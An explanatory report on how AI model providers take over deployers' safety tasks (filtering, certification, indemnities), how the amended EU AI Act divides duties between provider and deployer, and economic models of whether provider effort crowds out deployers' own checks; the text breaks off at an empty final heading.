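# When AI providers do deployers' safety work: effects on outcomes and on deployers' own checks

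## What providers take over, and the two claims about its effects

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence, such as banks, hospitals and employers, buy or rent a system from a company that has already trained a model, tested it and added some protections. The company that develops an AI model or tool and supplies it to others is the provider, and the organisation that uses the system under its own authority is the deployer. The two share safety work such as stopping abusive output, testing for mistakes, keeping records, monitoring the system in use and taking responsibility for harm when it fails. Much of this work would ordinarily fall to the deployer, but providers increasingly do all or part of it instead. A task that has moved to the provider in this way is an absorbed obligation.

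People disagree about the effects of providers doing this work. A provider that filters harmful output for thousands of deployers may protect people whom those deployers would never have protected on their own. The filtering may also give deployers a reason to stop checking, in which case nobody tests the system in the setting where it is used.

### The supply chain

Suppose a mid-sized lender wants a chatbot that answers questions about loans and tells people which products they might qualify for. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, meaning an AI model, such as a large language model, that people can adapt to many tasks. The model provider trained it and rents out access over the internet. A software firm, called a downstream provider, adds lending rules, standing instructions and a chat window, and sells the result to lenders. The lender, as deployer, loads its own rate tables,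 puts the chatbot on its website and decides when a member of staff should step in. The loan applicant has no contract with either technology company but bears the cost if the chatbot quotes the wrong rate.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the firm in the middle to a dealership, and the customer to the driver, who is responsible for how they drive. The comparison leaves out the applicant, whose position is something like a pedestrian's.

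AI supply chains differ in which companies can fix which problems. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes seven arrangements, from a company that builds everything in-house to one that only sends queries to another company's model. The in-house builder has full control but nobody to hand the work to. The company that sends queries may understand the system in outline, but only the developer can change the model or its training data. The lender in the example is in a similar position to the company that sends queries, as are many real deployers.

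### Four forms of absorption

A provider can do a safety task itself, vouch for the system with documents and certificates, equip the deployer to do the task, or pay when something goes wrong. These options leave the deployer with quite different amounts of work.

Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, is a clear case of doing the task. Microsoft applies content filters by default, unless the deployer changes the settings, so the lender's staff don't have to write them. For text, the filters grade both the user's message and the model's reply as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service blocks any message or reply that crosses the threshold, which is set at medium, and returns an error naming the category. Other filters check messages for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and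 check replies for protected text and code.

The filters still leave many problems uncovered. Microsoft trained and tested the four graded filters specifically on eight languages, warns that quality may vary in others, and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. Polish is not one of the eight, which matters to a lender whose customers write in it. The default threshold also lets through content graded "low", which on Microsoft's scale includes some content that displays stereotypes or prejudiced attitudes towards a group. The filters also have no category that would catch a wrong interest rate.

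Logging is split between the provider and the customer. Microsoft offers one built-in policy that checks whether a customer has turned on diagnostic logs and another that sets up the logging. Investigators can use these logs to retrace activity after a security incident. The customer can disable the check, and someone at the lender still has to read the logs.

Providers vouch through documents such as certificates and audit reports. Anthropic (2025) announced that the certification firm Schellman had issued it a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. For its commercial products, Anthropic also lists an information security certificate and audit reports on its controls. These documents cover Anthropic's own policies, roles and procedures. Schellman did not certify the lender's chatbot, and could not have. When Salesforce announced its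 own certificate for its AI agents and other products, it told customers that the certificate means companies "can move faster". This sales line is not evidence that any customer checks less, but it describes fairly exactly what critics worry about, since one way to move faster is to skip a check that someone else appears to have made. Vendors of hiring software vouch similarly by commissioning bias audits of their own tools.

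Brown also discusses documentation in the form of model cards and datasheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model and of its training data. Brown thinks they could let a deployer take on more of the assessment, because without them it does not know what it has bought, but cautions that people do not necessarily act on the information they have.

Equipping leaves the safety work with the deployer and tries to make it easier. With Microsoft's *Foundry Safety*, a customer can set severity thresholds for its own use and build its own filters, so the lender could write one that catches promises of loan approval. Microsoft (2024) also advertises compliance tools, transparency documents and an assurance programme for customers, and it publishes guides to red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. Of the four forms, equipping is the most likely to increase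 deployer diligence, meaning the deployer's own efforts to find and reduce risk through testing, monitoring, oversight and questioning the provider. It does so only if the lender has someone to use the tools.

Paying takes the form of an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's legal losses. The conditions are the interesting part. Microsoft undertakes to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its AI services produce, and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what customers of its configurable services must do to keep that cover. For a chatbot that generates text freely, the customer must:

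- give the model a standing instruction to avoid copyright infringement;
- keep the filters for protected text and for jailbreaks switched on;
- test its own product for reproduction of other people's content, and deal with any significant, continuing reproduction it finds;
- keep the report of those tests and hand it to Microsoft if a claim arises.

Berry (2025), in the analyst's report *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft's AI Services*, judges that few customers will meet the conditions for Microsoft's copyright protection. Still, the indemnity requires diligence from the deployer rather than replacing it. Customers of Microsoft's Copilot assistants with fixed safety systems face none of these requirements, so Microsoft offers indemnity both with and without them. The required diligence is narrow, however, and a lender could have a thorough report on copied news articles without knowing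 how often its chatbot misstates a rate.

Other providers' promises are similarly limited. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include an indemnity for intellectual property claims, but it excludes claims arising from the customer's own inputs, its modifications, or its combining the service with technology that Anthropic did not supply. The software firm and the lender mostly do this kind of modifying and combining. Outside the indemnity, Anthropic supplies its outputs "as is" and limits its liability to the previous twelve months' fees. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, likewise extend its indemnity to claims that output infringes intellectual property. OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for its use, and Anthropic's terms contain a similar clause.

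So if the chatbot misleads an applicant about a loan, these indemnities do not help the lender. The providers' written terms leave context-specific testing (testing on the data, people, tasks and workflow of the place of use) to the deployer. Legislation can divide the work differently, as the EU's does. Finding out what deployers actually do with their share requires evidence beyond the contracts.

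### The claim that providers are better placed

People who want providers to do more argue that a deployer, such as a lender, cannot manage risks that nobody has told it about. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reports the comments the agency received on AI accountability. Some commenters wanted developers held accountable because they make critical early decisions, have privileged knowledge and may be best positioned to manage certain risks. One commenter, the organisation SaferAI, wanted AI laboratories to carry out pre-deployment risk assessments, red teaming and third-party audits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and that a supplier may not realise it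 has created a risk.

Brown also cites a 2022 open letter in which European civil society groups argued that placing all legal obligations on downstream companies would make general-purpose systems less safe, because those companies are likely to lack the skills, capacity and access to change anything. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whom Brown also quotes, objects that such a shift excuses the actors best placed to reduce the risk and burdens smaller ones with duties they cannot afford. The letter's signatories noted that a single general-purpose system can underlie several hundred applications and that any failure in it will recur in all of them. Likewise, one repair by the provider reaches every lender using the system at once.

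The argument has a long history in product law. In 1916 New York's highest court held that the Buick Motor Company could not put a car on the market without simple tests of its parts. Later commentators have stressed that the buyer and the local dealer could see little of what happened in the factory. The lender can similarly see little of how a language model is trained.

All this is persuasive for faults in the model that look the same wherever it is used, but much less so for faults that appear only at the lender. The signatories of the 2022 letter knew this, and thought deployers were best placed to handle human oversight, quality management for the particular use, and additional testing of accuracy and robustness.

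### The claim that harm depends on context

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that most safety questions cannot be asked without first specifying where and how someone will use the model. Their main example is phishing, which uses fraudulent emails to trick people into clicking a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The only way to stop a model writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it writing emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse must mostly be outside the model.

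The essay's argument applies less clearly to the lender, because it is mainly about misuse. The essay says the argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures, including bias and accidents, and it sets aside over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice as a case where studying the model does make sense. A chatbot that gives bad advice about loans looks more like that last case than like phishing. The essay also says that red teaming and training models for safety are not useless. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either do not help. Given the essay's qualifications, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

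Comments to NTIA offer support that applies more directly to the lender. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the organisations that operate algorithms, because those organisations make the most important decisions about how the algorithms affect society. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, considered pre-deployment audits insufficient because they may not capture how a system later behaves in a particular setting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes one way this happens, in which a risk arises from the interaction of several suppliers' components and appears only once the user puts the system to work. For example, a sound model combined with the software firm's sound rules may still misread the lender's rate table.

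So far the claim is only that upstream work misses things, which opponents of the claim mostly accept. NTIA itself concluded that responsibility must be shared along the chain, with information flowing in both directions. The stronger claim is that upstream work gives deployers false confidence, so they cut back on checks they would otherwise have made. This is called crowding out, a fall in one party's safety effort caused by a rise in another's. The two sides mainly disagree about this second claim, and writing on AI supply chains offers only thin evidence for it.

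In the most cited study, *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged harms but nearly always placed responsibility for dealing with them elsewhere in the chain. One who worked on general tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer used it to make gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a demonstration system for machine translation, said he was not fully responsible for the underlying framework because others had written it. He also did not think it was his job to fix biased output, because an engineer further along the chain would know about bias. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the normal practice of dividing software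 into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the others.

The finding matters, but it is only indirect evidence for the charge of false confidence, because it shows builders assuming that deployers would check. If deployers also assume that builders have checked, everybody believes somebody else has tested the system. Widder and Nafus did not ask lenders or hospitals whether they relax when a provider adds a safeguard, and they did not compare products with and without safeguards. Later papers tend to restate the idea without adding this evidence about deployers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the interviews for the point that people take responsibility only for components under their direct control, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly redirect blame.

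### What evidence would decide between them

Arguments on this subject often confuse the outcome, meaning how often and how badly the chatbot harms applicants, with the lender's diligence. One can improve while the other gets worse.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the chatbot would make 100 harmful errors a month with no safeguards and no testing. The lender's own tests would remove half the errors of each kind. The provider's safeguards remove 90 per cent of the errors that look the same across all its customers, and none of those that depend on this lender's products and applicants. The table shows the errors that remain.

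| | 60 general errors, 40 local | 40 general errors, 60 local |
|---|---|---|
| Lender tests, no provider safeguards | 50 | 50 |
| Provider safeguards, lender stops testing | 46 | 64 |
| Provider safeguards, lender keeps testing | 23 | 32 |

The lender's diligence collapses in both columns, but applicants end up slightly better off than when the lender tested alone in the left-hand column and clearly worse off in the right-hand one. Proof that absorption crowds out deployers' checks would therefore not show that it does harm, and proof of better outcomes would not show that deployers were still checking. The effect on outcomes depends largely on what share of the harm is local, which will differ between a chatbot that might insult people and one that might misprice a loan.

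Outcomes and diligence are also hard to measure. A deployer's own incident records are an unreliable measure of outcomes, because a lender that tests carefully finds more faults than one that does not look, so the careless lender can appear safer. Someone other than the lender has to count the faults, for instance by sending in test customers with known circumstances and comparing the answers they get with the correct ones. For diligence, records of test cases, dates, faults found and changes made are stronger evidence than a deployer's survey answers. Microsoft's copyright conditions happen to create such records, but only about copied content, and the customer keeps them in its own files unless a claim arises.

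The hardest requirement is a fair comparison. Lenders with the most provider safeguards might also test the most even if safeguards don't encourage testing, because a large bank can afford both the better product and a testing team it would have had anyway. Size and money affect both safeguards and testing, which statisticians call confounding, and here it would hide any crowding out. Brown stresses how unequal resources are along these chains, so the distortion could be large. Confounding can also make crowding out look worse than it is. A small lender may choose a ready-made product with fixed protections because it has nobody to test anything, and in a simple comparison the protections would look like the cause of the missing tests.

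Randomly assigning safeguards to some deployers and not others would avoid this problem, but few providers would want to withhold a protection. It would be more practical to study cases where a provider switches a safeguard on for all its existing customers on a single date. Researchers could record the same lenders' checks and errors before and after that date, and compare them with lenders that already had the safeguard on. A lender's size does not change overnight, so it could not explain a sudden drop in testing, though a new model released in the same week could.

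## What EU law lets a deployer take from its provider

The standard contracts of the large model companies leave customers to test the models where they use them. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The amended Act assigns some tasks to the provider and others to the deployer, and one provision expressly allows a deployer to rely on an assessment the provider has made.

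Most of these tasks arise only for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. A system that scores applicants is clearly high-risk, but the lender's chatbot is a borderline case, since telling people which loans they might qualify for comes close to judging their credit.

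For example, a bank might buy a finished credit-scoring system from a vendor that sells the same product, under its own name, to forty banks. The system scores applicants on their income, debts and payment history, and a loan officer makes the decision. The vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

### What the vendor has to supply

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reprints the amended articles, lists twelve duties for providers of high-risk systems under Article 16. Providers must, among other things, run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) and attach the CE marking that signals conformity.

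For credit scoring, the marking rests on the vendor's own assessment, so a bank would be wrong to take it as proof of independent testing. Outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one Annex III category, biometric systems, as the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation confirm.

Article 13 matters more to the bank because it governs what the bank learns about the product. The vendor must supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks, and how to interpret the output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data and report performance for particular groups of people. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 changes left Articles 13 and 14 unchanged.

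An accuracy figure in the instructions comes from the vendor's test data. Article 10 requires that data to take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the vendor intends the system to be used. But for a product with forty customers, that setting is something like "consumer lending in Poland", rather than the circumstances of the one bank whose borrowers are mostly seasonal farm workers with irregular incomes.

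Article 14(3) splits human oversight in a similar way. The provider builds some measures into the product where technically feasible, such as a screen showing which facts lowered a score or a button that overrides it. It only identifies others, which the deployer then puts into practice. For example, the provider might specify that a loan officer should review every score close to the cut-off, but it can't make sure the officer reads the file.

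### What the bank has to do itself

The deployer's duties are mainly in Article 26, and several of them refer to the vendor's documentation. The bank must use and monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system.

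If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the bank must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the bank must inform the vendor immediately, then the authorities.

A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, and it keeps the system's logs as part of the records that law already requires. Other deployers must keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the deployer's control. If the provider hosts the scoring system on its own servers and holds the logs there, Article 16 requires the provider to keep them. A purchasing decision about hosting can therefore shift a safety task from the deployer to the provider, even if no one discussed safety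 when making it.

Article 26 does not expressly require a bank to test the system on its own applicants before using it. The duties on input data and monitoring come closest, and a careful bank might well conclude that it cannot meet them without such a test. Banking supervisors may also demand one. But a bank that reads the instructions, appoints a trained loan officer, checks its data feeds and monitors the system in use could plausibly argue that it has complied with Article 26 without measuring how often the score is wrong for its own customers. This gap is considerable if the harm is mostly local.

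The Omnibus made one kind of local test easier. To check whether a score disadvantages an ethnic group, the bank may need data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category and normally bars anyone from processing. A new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The bank must delete the data afterwards. It must also keep other parties from accessing them, so the text appears to require the bank to run any check that uses these data in-house rather than send them to the vendor for a bias report. The article explicitly does not oblige deployers to run the check.

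### Borrowing the provider's impact assessment

Article 27, on the fundamental rights impact assessment, gives deployers the clearest permission to rely on a provider's work. In this assessment, the deployer describes in writing, before first using a system, how it could affect people's rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Most private companies do not have to write one. The law firm Freshfields explains that public bodies and private providers of public services must do so for most Annex III uses, as must deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Our bank must therefore write one.

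The assessment has six parts:

- the bank's own processes in which it will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the groups of people likely to be affected in that specific context;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how the bank will carry out human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its complaint procedure.

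Article 27(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, allows the deployer to rely "in similar cases" on earlier impact assessments or on existing ones carried out by the provider. The Omnibus did not change this provision.

How much work the bank can save depends on what counts as a similar case, which the paragraph doesn't define. On a generous reading, forty banks that use one product to score personal loans are forty similar cases, and the vendor can write one assessment for all of them. A strict reading starts from the six parts of the assessment. The vendor can describe much of the risks and oversight, but it doesn't know how this bank handles complaints or who applies to it for loans. An assessment that leaves these facts generic doesn't describe the "specific context" that the article requires. The strict reading seems better, but the generous one takes less work,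 and no court has yet had to choose between them.

Two other provisions limit how far the bank can rely on the vendor's assessment. The bank must update the assessment when it considers that any part is out of date, and it must send the results to the supervising authority on an official template. The Omnibus also lets a deployer refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy in parts of it, where the two assessments overlap. This lets the bank reuse its own work rather than the vendor's conclusions.

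The table sorts the duties in the example. "Impossible to hand over" means the vendor lacks the facts or the authority to do the task. The sorting is an interpretation of the articles, not an official classification.

| Duty | Article | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Design, technical documentation, conformity assessment, CE marking | 16 | Provider |
| Instructions for use | 13 | Provider |
| Oversight tools built into the product | 14(3) | Provider |
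| Using the system as instructed | 26(1) | Bank, with the provider's material |
| Appointing competent overseers with real authority | 26(2) | Impossible to hand over |
| Relevant and representative input data | 26(4) | Bank, with the provider's material |
| Monitoring the system in use | 26(5) | Bank, with the provider's material |
| Suspending the system, reporting risks and incidents the bank finds | 26(5) | Impossible to hand over |
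| Keeping logs | 16(e), 26(6) | Provider for the logs it controls, bank for the rest |
| Data protection impact assessment | 26(9) | Bank, with the provider's material |
| Telling applicants about the system | 26(11) | Bank, with the provider's material |
| Cooperating with authorities over the bank's own use | 26(12) | Impossible to hand over |
| Rights assessment: risks and oversight | 27(1)(d)–(e) | Bank, with the provider's material |
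| Rights assessment: own processes, frequency, people affected, complaints | 27(1)(a)–(c), (f) | Impossible to hand over, on the strict reading |
| Sending the results to the authority | 27(3) | Impossible to hand over |
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | 4 | Bank, with the provider's material |

Many of the bank's tasks fall in the middle category, where the law requires the deployer to act but how well it acts depends on what the provider wrote. A bank can think these tasks through or copy its answers from the provider's manual, and the articles do little to distinguish between the two.

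### How a deployer becomes a provider

The division of duties holds only while the bank leaves the product largely unchanged. Under Article 25, the bank takes on all the provider's duties in any of three situations.

A deployer can become the provider in three ways. The simplest is rebranding. If the bank puts its own name or trademark on the vendor's scoring system, it counts as the provider. The second is a substantial modification, roughly a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Retraining the system on the bank's own loan book could qualify. The third is a new purpose that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If the lender from the earlier example began using its general chatbot to judge creditworthiness, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing any code.

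The modification rule can give a deployer some reason not to fix faults, or not to look for them. Suppose the bank tests the product and finds that it underrates seasonal workers. The obvious remedy is to adjust the system, but a large enough adjustment would make the bank responsible for all the provider's duties. Changes foreseen in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so a vendor can avoid this problem by planning for local adjustment from the start, though it is unclear whether vendors will do so.

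When the role of provider passes to the bank, the original vendor stops being the provider of that particular system but must help its successor. In the Omnibus, the European Union specified that the vendor must supply sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. A vendor owes none of this help, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is wide, because the maker of a general chatbot could write such a restriction into its terms. A lender that ignored the restriction would then take on the provider's duties with no right to the vendor's documentation.

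General-purpose models have a separate test. Someone who modifies one can become the provider of a new model, with its own documentation duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set an indicative threshold based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the "systemic risk" class, which covers the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

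Few banks will come near the compute threshold for becoming a model's provider. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A bank that tunes a model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens uses about 6 × 8×10⁹ × 10⁸ = 4.8×10¹⁸ operations. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 3.3×10²², nearly 7,000 times as much. A bank below the threshold does not become the provider of the model, but if it tunes the model to score loan applicants, it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

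### What passes down the chain, and what contracts can change

Suppose the vendor's scoring system uses another company's language model to read payslips. Under Article 53(1)(b), the model's provider must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must cover, among other things, how to integrate the model and what kind of data went into it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are classed as posing systemic risk.

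Article 53 entitles the scoring vendor, as a downstream provider, to this information, but gives the bank nothing directly. If the language model often misreads handwritten payslips, the bank finds out only if the model company tells the vendor and the vendor puts it in the instructions, or if the bank tests for it.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of free and open-source general-purpose models are not. Read literally, this means that a developer who posts a model online for anyone to download owes a written agreement to every company that builds it into a high-risk system, which seems impractical. The AI Office, the Commission's department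 for AI, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The bank is again not a party unless it has become the provider.

Only the rebranding rule explicitly allows a contract to change who holds the provider's obligations. It applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate them otherwise, so a bank that sells loans under its own brand using a vendor's engine can agree that the vendor keeps the provider's duties. The rules on substantial modification and new purposes contain no such wording, and neither does Article 26. The bank may pay the vendor to prepare monitoring reports or train its loan officers, but if nobody monitors the system, the authority will hold the bank responsible.

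Contracts can shift financial liability, and the published evidence suggests that they mostly shift it away from the provider. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examined the standard terms of a sample of generative AI companies in early 2023. It found companies presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines, and passing responsibility for infringing output to users. Like the providers' terms described earlier, these are non-negotiable terms for general services. A bank buying a scoring system can negotiate, so its contract may allocate liability differently, but such contracts are rarely public.

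A liability cap of one year's fees, like Anthropic's, would limit how much the bank could recover from its provider. If the bank pays €200,000 a year for the system and a fault misprices 3,000 loans at a cost of €400 each, the loss is €1.2 million, and the bank could recover at most €200,000. Vendors adopt caps to protect themselves, but where the bank bears the loss, a cap also leaves it with a financial reason to find the fault first. The cap gives the bank no such reason if the harm falls on applicants who never learn that the system wrongly refused them.

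### The position in December 2026

Almost none of the high-risk regime applies yet. The duties in Articles 13, 14, 25, 26 and 27 were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's main stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that national authorities had been appointed late. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were pleased with the delay, though transparency rules for chatbots still applied from August 2026.

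A provider that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but such standards are still scarce. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports one so far for high-risk systems, on quality management for providers, with the rest still in development.

Providers of general-purpose models have had to give downstream companies documentation since August 2025. The duty on AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly, has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" its development, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The change should matter less than it seems for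 the bank's loan officers, because Article 26(2) will separately require competent and trained overseers. But for deployers of ordinary systems, such as the lender with its chatbot, the literacy rule was one of the few duties that covered their own staff.

The Commission is issuing its guidance on the AI Act in stages. In May 2026 it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) reserves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice and leaves the obligations of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The Commission's list of planned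 guidance, reposted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate documents on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. A bank that wants to know whether it may retrain its scoring system needs those two most.

The impact assessment is further along. On 16 November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on a draft template and invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Comments are due by 15 January 2027. A draft explanatory notice covers how the deployer's assessment relates to the provider's obligations, so the final notice could reduce the disagreement over "similar cases".

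Many systems will be exempt from the new duties even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the vendor sold the first unit of that type and model before that date. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 and be exempt from both the Article 26 duties and the impact assessment, provided that the vendor had lawfully sold an identical one to another customer by November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

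The Act establishes what a bank may hand over, but nobody can yet measure whether deployers check less under it when providers do more, because the relevant duties have not begun. The exemption for older systems will allow a comparison between banks with exempt products and banks with covered ones, but vendors can choose to sell early to escape the rules, and the banks that buy from them may differ too. The impact assessments look more promising. From December 2027 authorities will receive completed templates from every covered bank, which will make it possible to count how many banks with the same vendor describe their own complaint procedures in the same words.

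## Economic models of shared safety effort

It will be years before anyone can measure how deployers respond to the AI Act. But since the 1970s, economists have studied how much care two parties will take when each can prevent an accident, and whether more care by one means less by the other. They use simplified models that assume each party understands the risks and minimizes its own costs. These models can help work out what would have to be true for such crowding out to do harm, but they can't show how lenders actually behave.

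### Accidents that two parties can prevent

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, analyzes an accident between a driver (the injurer) and a cyclist (the victim). The accident would cost the cyclist 100. Taking care costs the driver 3 and the cyclist 2.

| Who takes care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
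| Cyclist only | 12% | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Driver only | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Both | 6% | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The cyclist's care reduces the expected loss by 3 if the driver is careless and by 4 if the driver is careful, so a careful driver gives the cyclist slightly more reason to be careful. The two efforts are complements because each is worth more when the other is present. Efforts are substitutes if one can replace the other.

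Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident they cause, so a fully compensated cyclist has no reason to spend 2 on care, and the total cost is 13 instead of 11. Two common legal rules avoid this. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay only if they were less careful than the court's standard. Drivers therefore meet the standard, and cyclists take care because they bear the remaining losses. The other rule is strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless cyclist gets no compensation.

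AI contracts contain versions of most of these rules. An unconditional indemnity works like strict liability, because a lender whose provider will pay for a harm has little financial reason to look for it. Microsoft's copyright terms, which protect only customers who test their own products, work like the defence of contributory negligence. Terms that leave all losses with the customer work like having no liability rule, under which only the cyclist in the example takes care and the total cost is 14.

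That last result is too pessimistic for products that people pay for. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) points out that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller a reason to be careful even without liability. But lenders know far less about the risks of the language models they rent.

A bigger problem with comparing the lender to the cyclist is that much of the harm falls on applicants. If they never find out about it, the provider and the lender are both like a driver whom nobody will sue.

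### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The two efforts are complements with Shavell's numbers, but they could be substitutes with different numbers. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares three ways separate efforts can combine, using the defence of a city as an illustration. In the total effort case, the strength of a wall depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest link case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

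In Varian's model, a party's payoff is the probability that the system works times the value *v* it places on success, minus its effort times the cost *c* of each unit. In both the total-effort and best-shot cases, the party with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work. Crowding out is then complete, but it doesn't make the system less reliable, because the free riders' work would only have replaced work that somebody else is doing. The system is still less reliable than it should be, since the working party ignores the benefit to the others. The wrong party may also be doing the work, for instance if the lender cares most about errors but the provider could prevent them at lower cost.

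In the weakest-link case, by contrast, effort above the other party's level is wasted, so each party matches the other up to the most it is willing to do. If the provider does more, the lender either does more too or keeps its effort the same. If the lender stopped checking, reliability would collapse no matter how hard the provider worked.

Crowding out is fairly harmless when the provider's and deployer's efforts are substitutes. It is dangerous when they are complements, but in that case a well-informed deployer that bears its own losses has no reason to cut back. Crowding out therefore does serious harm only if either the deployer wrongly believes that the provider's work replaces its own or somebody else bears the losses. Critics of absorbed obligations need evidence of at least one of these conditions.

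Reduced effort can be harmful even when one party's checks can replace the other's. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding a backup can make a system less reliable through free riding. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90 per cent of errors. If two reviewers share the job and each relaxes, independently catching 60 per cent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of errors, compared with 10 per cent for the single reviewer. The loss from their reduced effort outweighs the benefit of having a second reviewer.

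The way efforts combine also affects who should pay for failures. Varian finds that when reliability depends on total effort, the best result comes from making the party with the lowest cost of prevention bear all the losses. If that party is the provider, it doesn't matter that a compensated lender stops checking. This rule fails when reliability depends on the weakest link, because the whole system fails once the compensated party stops making an effort, so the law needs a standard of care instead. Lengthening the supply chain with parties whose costs vary makes a total-effort system more reliable, since a new party may be a more capable contributor, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

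A model provider usually acts before its deployers, and this order can affect reliability. Varian shows that in a total-effort system, the party that moves first can sometimes do nothing and leave the work to the other. Reliability is then equal to or lower than it would be if both had chosen at once. Two recent papers on AI supply chains assume that the provider moves first, but they reach different conclusions about the effects of regulation.

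### Deployers that top up the provider's work

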